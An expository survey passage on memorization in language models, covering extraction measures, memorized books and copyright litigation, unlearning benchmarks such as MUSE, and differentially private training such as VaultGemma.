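The wedding sentence has 61,036 copies in C4, which makes it the kind of text a model is most likely to reproduce. Yet a document containing only this sentence would have a counterfactual memorization score near zero, because the OUT models, which are trained without that document on a random quarter of C4, would still have about 15,000 copies of the sentence in their data.

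The same pattern appears in the RealNews scores. Zhang and colleagues examined 2 million documents and found that about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate among them. Within this group, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Documents with more near-duplicates therefore tended to have lower scores, but a correlation of this size leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

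They also compared the original C4 with the version from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicates, and found no significant difference in the distribution of counterfactual memorization scores. Removing near-duplicates had cut copied output tenfold, but it had removed only about 3% of the documents and hardly any of the high-scoring ones.

A document that occurs only once and has a high counterfactual memorization score may also be extractable with the right prompt. Extraction is the relevant measure for keeping a passage out of a model's output. Counterfactual memorization is more useful for deciding whether removing one particular document would make a difference.

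### Near-copies and probabilities

Exact matching misses training text that a model reproduces with trivial changes. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that blocks every exact copy of training text. A model with this filter would pass an exact-match test, but it still leaked memorized information in slightly altered form.

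Greedy decoding is also too narrow a test, because many applications choose at random among the likely next tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability of generating the target text:

p = Pr(s₁ | prompt) × Pr(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × … × Pr(s₅₀ | prompt, s₁, …, s₄₉)

The chance of getting the text at least once in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Later studies count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.001. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.87 per token, which is very unusual for text that a model has not memorized.

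Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extended this to near-copies. They wanted the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. There are too many of these to check individually, so the algorithm keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and, at the end, adds up the probabilities of those within five edits. The result is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near-copies.

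They illustrate the difference with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, an online companion to the paper. The most probable continuation from Meta's Llama 1 13B ended in an ellipsis where the book has a period, so the exact greedy test counts the passage as not extracted. The exact text had a probability of 14%, and the near-copies found by the search brought the total to about 72%.

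The table shows how much the results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, depend on the choice of test. It gives the percentage of passages extracted from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the model's training data.

| Match required | Greedy continuation only | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| Within five edits | 1.62 | 2.57 |

The most lenient test finds four times as many passages as the strictest. All the tests gave rates close to zero on Wikipedia text newer than the training data, so the extra passages that the looser tests find are not just lucky guesses.

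The gap between the greedy and probabilistic rates also widened with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing near-copies added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Exact matching can therefore understate how quickly memorization grows with model size. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorization in one small model happens early in training. It also questions whether strict matching is a robust definition of memorization.

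### Why averages mislead about particular books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction for individual books, whereas most extraction studies report an average over randomly chosen passages. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked half of these 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

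The procedure takes a 100-token passage starting every ten characters in the book. It prompts the model with the first half of each passage and computes the probability that the model will produce the exact second half. A book's coverage is the percentage of its characters that fall in at least one second half whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

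| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, probability ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, probability ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, probability ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 43.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 4.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

On average, only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but memorization was uneven across books. If all 200,000 books were the same length, that average could come from memorizing 0.6% of each book or all of 1,200 books, and the results are closer to the second case. Most of the 200 books measured had coverage below 2%, but the model had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter*. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the team got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

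For books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data cutoff, the test found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the high coverage of the older books.

The book results support the earlier findings on prompt length and duplication but complicate the one on model size. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Passages that several companies' models had memorized were often famous quotations with many copies online. Larger models usually memorized more, but not for every book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B had slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures are tiny. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size.

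### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the upper limit. As in the randomization test, they trained models on data with no patterns to learn, in this case random sequences of tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. That is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per sequence. The amount memorized is

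bits in the dataset − bits needed to encode the dataset using the model's predictions

As the team enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models were small, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different group of models, so the figure depends on the setup.

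Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text that they had carefully deduplicated. Models trained on small datasets could reproduce every training passage from a 32-token prompt. With large datasets, the extraction rate fell to almost exactly the rate for text outside the training data, so the remaining successful extractions came from generalization. The results for books are consistent with this because they held up in a comparison with unseen text. Popular books also have many copies and quotations online, whereas Morris and colleagues measured an average over text without repeats.

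The capacity limit does not prevent a model from memorizing whole works either. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Modern models are trained on several terabytes of text, so the model could not memorize most of its data. But if it stored nothing else, it could hold more than 100,000 uncompressed books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it could hold about 25,000. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models.

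### Extraction as evidence in copyright cases

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, and one emerging question is whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts applying current US law to find copies only of works that are easy to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B might contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Because of such differences, Cooper and colleagues argued in their study of books that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. US courts have not yet decided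 the question. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses that he formerly represented defendants in some of the US cases, including Meta in the suit that Kadrey brought. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cautions that people who cite extraction research in court do not always check whether their evidence comes from a valid procedure or supports a claim as broad as theirs.

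## Removing training data from a model and checking that it is gone

Deleting a document from a training collection does not change the models already trained on it. There are several reasons to remove it from the models too. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and California law contains a similar right. Authors and publishers object to the use of copyrighted text. Developers may want to remove mislabeled examples, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

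The standard for success is the retrained model, which learns from the retain set alone and so is like an OUT model for the whole forget set. But retraining a large language model means repeating most of its training, and requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait and handle both at once.

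Approximate unlearning modifies the existing model instead. Some methods use only the model and the forget set, and Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this is not enough for some learning algorithms. In one example, a program learns where the positive points on a line begin and stores only the leftmost one. Suppose that point is 3 and must be deleted. After retraining, the program would store the next positive point, which might be 4 in one dataset and 40 in another. The stored point and the deletion request are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only these can give the right result for both. To support later deletions, the program would have to store more of its training data than it otherwise needs. The proofs cover simple learners, not neural networks, but gradient ascent, a common unlearning method for language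 models, also uses only the model and the forget set.

### The six criteria

MUSE is a benchmark for unlearning in language models, and Zhang is the last of its ten listed authors. It has two datasets. News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which the team divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trained on. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is pages about them from a fan wiki. The first three criteria reflect what the owners of the data want, and the other three what the developer needs:

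1. No verbatim repetition. The team prompts the model with the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the original. The measure, ROUGE-L, gives credit for words that appear in the same order in both.
2. No retained knowledge. GPT-4 wrote questions about details in the forget set, such as which post a Scottish politician had just taken up. ROUGE measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.
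3. No privacy leakage. Membership inference should not reveal that the model once trained on the forget set.
4. Preserved usefulness. The model should still answer questions about the retain set.
5. Larger removals. The team enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and tracked the model's usefulness.
6. Repeated requests. The team divided the enlarged set into four parts, removed them one after another and again tracked usefulness.

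The privacy test looks at the tokens in each passage to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. In text from the training data, even these tend to be fairly probable. The result is a number called the AUC, which here is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar than a random passage from the holdout set. At 0, every forget-set passage looks more familiar than every holdout passage. At 1, every one looks less familiar, and at 0.5 the attacker can only guess. The score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

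privacy score = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

In an invented example, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.50. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.20 scores 100 × (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −60. The method has removed too little, because the model still tends to give the forget set a higher probability than text it was never trained on. A model with an AUC of 0.80 scores +60, because it now tends to give the forget set a lower probability than such text. This also leaks information. If a hospital's model gives one patient's record an unnaturally low probability, an attacker can infer that the record was once in the training data. A model with an AUC of 0.51 scores +2 and passes, since MUSE accepts scores between −5 and 5.

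### How eight methods performed

The team used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for News and ICLM for Books, because neither had been trained on the forget set. They fine-tuned one copy of each on the forget and retain sets together, and another on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained model. Fine-tuning makes it practical to produce a retrained model, but it also means that the models learned the forget set in a short final stage, so the results may not carry over to documents from the middle of a long training run.

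The eight methods come from four families:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) has the same aim but limits how far the model moves from the original.
- Task vectors start with a copy of the model that has overfitted the forget set. The method computes how the copy's weights differ from the original's and subtracts that difference from the original.
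- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar overfitted copy, but lowers the probability of the tokens that the copy favors.

The team tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either of two safeguards. One safeguard continues ordinary training on data the model should retain, and the other penalizes changes to the model's predictions on such data. The table gives the News results. In the first two columns, lower is better, and the retrained model's scores are the target.

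| Model or method | Verbatim repetition | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy score | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
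| NPO, continued training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The retrained model scores above zero on the forget set because it can guess some words and answers without having read the articles. Four methods matched or beat it on both repetition and knowledge, but each lost about half or more of the model's usefulness. Gradient ascent came closest to passing the privacy test, but the resulting model could not answer any questions. Task vectors preserved usefulness only because they removed almost nothing.

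On Books, every method failed the privacy test, with scores from −57.5 to 56.5, and left the model less useful than the retrained one. With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, the model became less useful as the forget set grew and as removal requests accumulated. The team concluded that the methods were not ready for real use.

### Later results and criticisms

Some methods from 2026 do much better on News. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which redirects the model's internal activations while it runs. It had a privacy score of −1.0 and a verbatim score of 19.9, and its usefulness score of 55.3 matched the retrained model's. *Nullify* (2026), which also steers activations, reports a privacy score of −5.18, just outside the accepted range. Steering may offer little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can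 run the model without it.

Privacy on Books has been harder to achieve. *RA²* (2026) reduced verbatim repetition from 99.8 to 12.89, slightly below the retrained model's level, but its privacy score of −58.15 was no better than before the removal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) kept usefulness at 62.5 with a privacy score of −51.0. *SAUL* (2026) brought the privacy score closer to zero, at −16.66, but usefulness fell to 48.25. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, since *GROM*'s (2026) edit takes 0.3 minutes on one processor, compared with 18 to 62.5 minutes for the gradient-based methods in the same test.

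Results from different papers are hard to compare. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes research on the subject as fragmented and offers a common framework, which it uses to compare eight methods on ten measures. MUSE also has no measure of fluency. The GUARD-IT paper points out that a model that can no longer write coherent text scores zero on repetition and knowledge, just like one that has forgotten only the right material. The usefulness score reveals the worst of these failures, but a reader who looks only at the forgetting scores would rank an incoherent model first.

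A more serious criticism is that most benchmarks test the model only in its current state. Mengying Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, argue that a test should also measure how easily the model can recover what it lost. They removed one class of images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with several methods, then made small changes to the weights to bring the knowledge back. Of the approximate methods, only fine-tuning stayed close to the retrained model under this attack. The experiment doesn't directly test ordinary data, because the images had been altered to make them hard to learn from, but it does show that a low score straight after removal can be misleading.

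### Removing documents or removing knowledge

GUARD-IT scored 0.7 on knowledge of the News forget set, far below the 33.1 of the model retrained without those articles. The retrained model could still answer some of the questions, so by that standard GUARD-IT removed too much. It did well if the goal is to keep the model from revealing those facts.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They call the first "untraining", which undoes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. The result should match a model trained without those examples. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior or body of knowledge, of which the forget set is only a sample. The result should then match a model trained without any examples of that behavior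 or knowledge, including those outside the forget set.

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model trained to recognize shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles because it has learned from many other circles, but it no longer recognizes the star because the data contained few other stars. After unlearning, it recognizes no circles or stars. The two circles have low counterfactual memorization scores, so undoing their effect requires almost no change to the model.

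A request to delete personal data usually calls for untraining, but proposals to remove dangerous knowledge call for removing the knowledge itself, whichever documents it came from. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the influence of 1,000 documents about making a pathogen more harmful. The model could still explain the same facts if it had also learned them from other documents. Membership inference is the wrong test here because it could find no trace of the 1,000 documents while the knowledge remained. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data.

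The standard is also harder to apply, because usually nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's knowledge of a subject, and some abilities come from so many examples that no clear set exists. The paper is a position paper without new experiments, and its definition of unlearning is only a sketch. But the distinction means that a developer who says dangerous knowledge is gone needs to test questions that the forget set does not cover and check whether a little further training brings the answers back.

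### How removal can harm others

Even perfect retraining can have side effects. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), which Zhang co-authored, tested what happens when a developer deletes the examples most exposed to membership inference. For each image, the attack checks whether the target model's confidence is closer to that of models trained with the image or models trained without it, each trained on a random half of the data.

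The team used 200,000 models to score how exposed each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 was, then deleted the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that had not been used in training. At that setting, it identified 1.5% of all the training images before the deletion, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, so some images that had looked safe had become exposed.

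The result seems to occur because similar images reduce one another's exposure. For ten of the images whose exposure rose most, deleting 25 influential neighbors produced more than half of the increase. This fits the long-tail argument, because deletions can leave an image as the only one of its kind. Chance does not explain the result, since scores from two separate groups of 100,000 models were almost identical. The smaller dataset does not explain it either, because deleting 5,000 random images had no such effect.

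One person's deletion request can therefore reduce another person's privacy, and an attacker could choose requests with that aim. A privacy audit also holds only for the exact dataset that the auditor tested. The experiments used small image datasets, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. *Unlearn and Burn* (2025), which dblp lists among Zhang's papers, found that malicious removal requests can also destroy a model's accuracy.

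### Limiting memorization during training

The alternative is to limit what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *R* of possible outcomes,

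Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in R] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. If an attacker using any method wrongly flags one in 10,000 records that were not in the training data, the chance of correctly flagging a record that was in the data is at most about 7.4 in 10,000.

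The usual method for training with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of SGD that limits each example's contribution to an update and then adds random noise to the total. Deleting one record from the resulting model requires little or no further work, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, because training without that record would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model. This guarantee weakens as the number of deleted records grows. It also doesn't remove knowledge that many records share, since DP-SGD allows a model to learn what they have in common.

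In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the entire training of a language model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang was one of the project's three technical leads. The guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, covers a single record, defined as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can contain several short documents or only part of a long one, so a record does not correspond to a document or a person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record. By the usual rule for groups of records, the ε for seven copies is 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. The formal protection is therefore weakest for repeated text, which ordinary models are most likely to reproduce.

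The team also tested memorization directly. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They found no exact copies and no near-copies (continuations within 10% of the original by edit distance). Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount. Other prompts might still extract training data, but the differential privacy guarantee does not depend on this test.

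Training with differential privacy produces a weaker model. The table compares VaultGemma with two other models, a similar-sized one trained without differential privacy and the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The scores are percentages on tests of elementary science, everyday situations and trivia.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
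| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

Later studies found that the loss depends on the task. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma, after ordinary fine-tuning, sorted news by topic about as well as Llama 3.2 1B (0.907 against 0.901), but it did much worse on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.599 against 0.795). *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD is poorly suited to many deployed models because it protects against attackers who have the weights, while users see only the outputs.

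Factual accuracy also suffers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. The models differ in more than privacy, and the automatic checker did not always agree with human readers. But Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%.

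The team then trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without noise, one appearance in each of 15 epochs was enough. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. These thresholds apply only to this small experiment, since VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly with an ε of 2. Private training impairs the learning of rare facts most, as Feldman's theory predicts.
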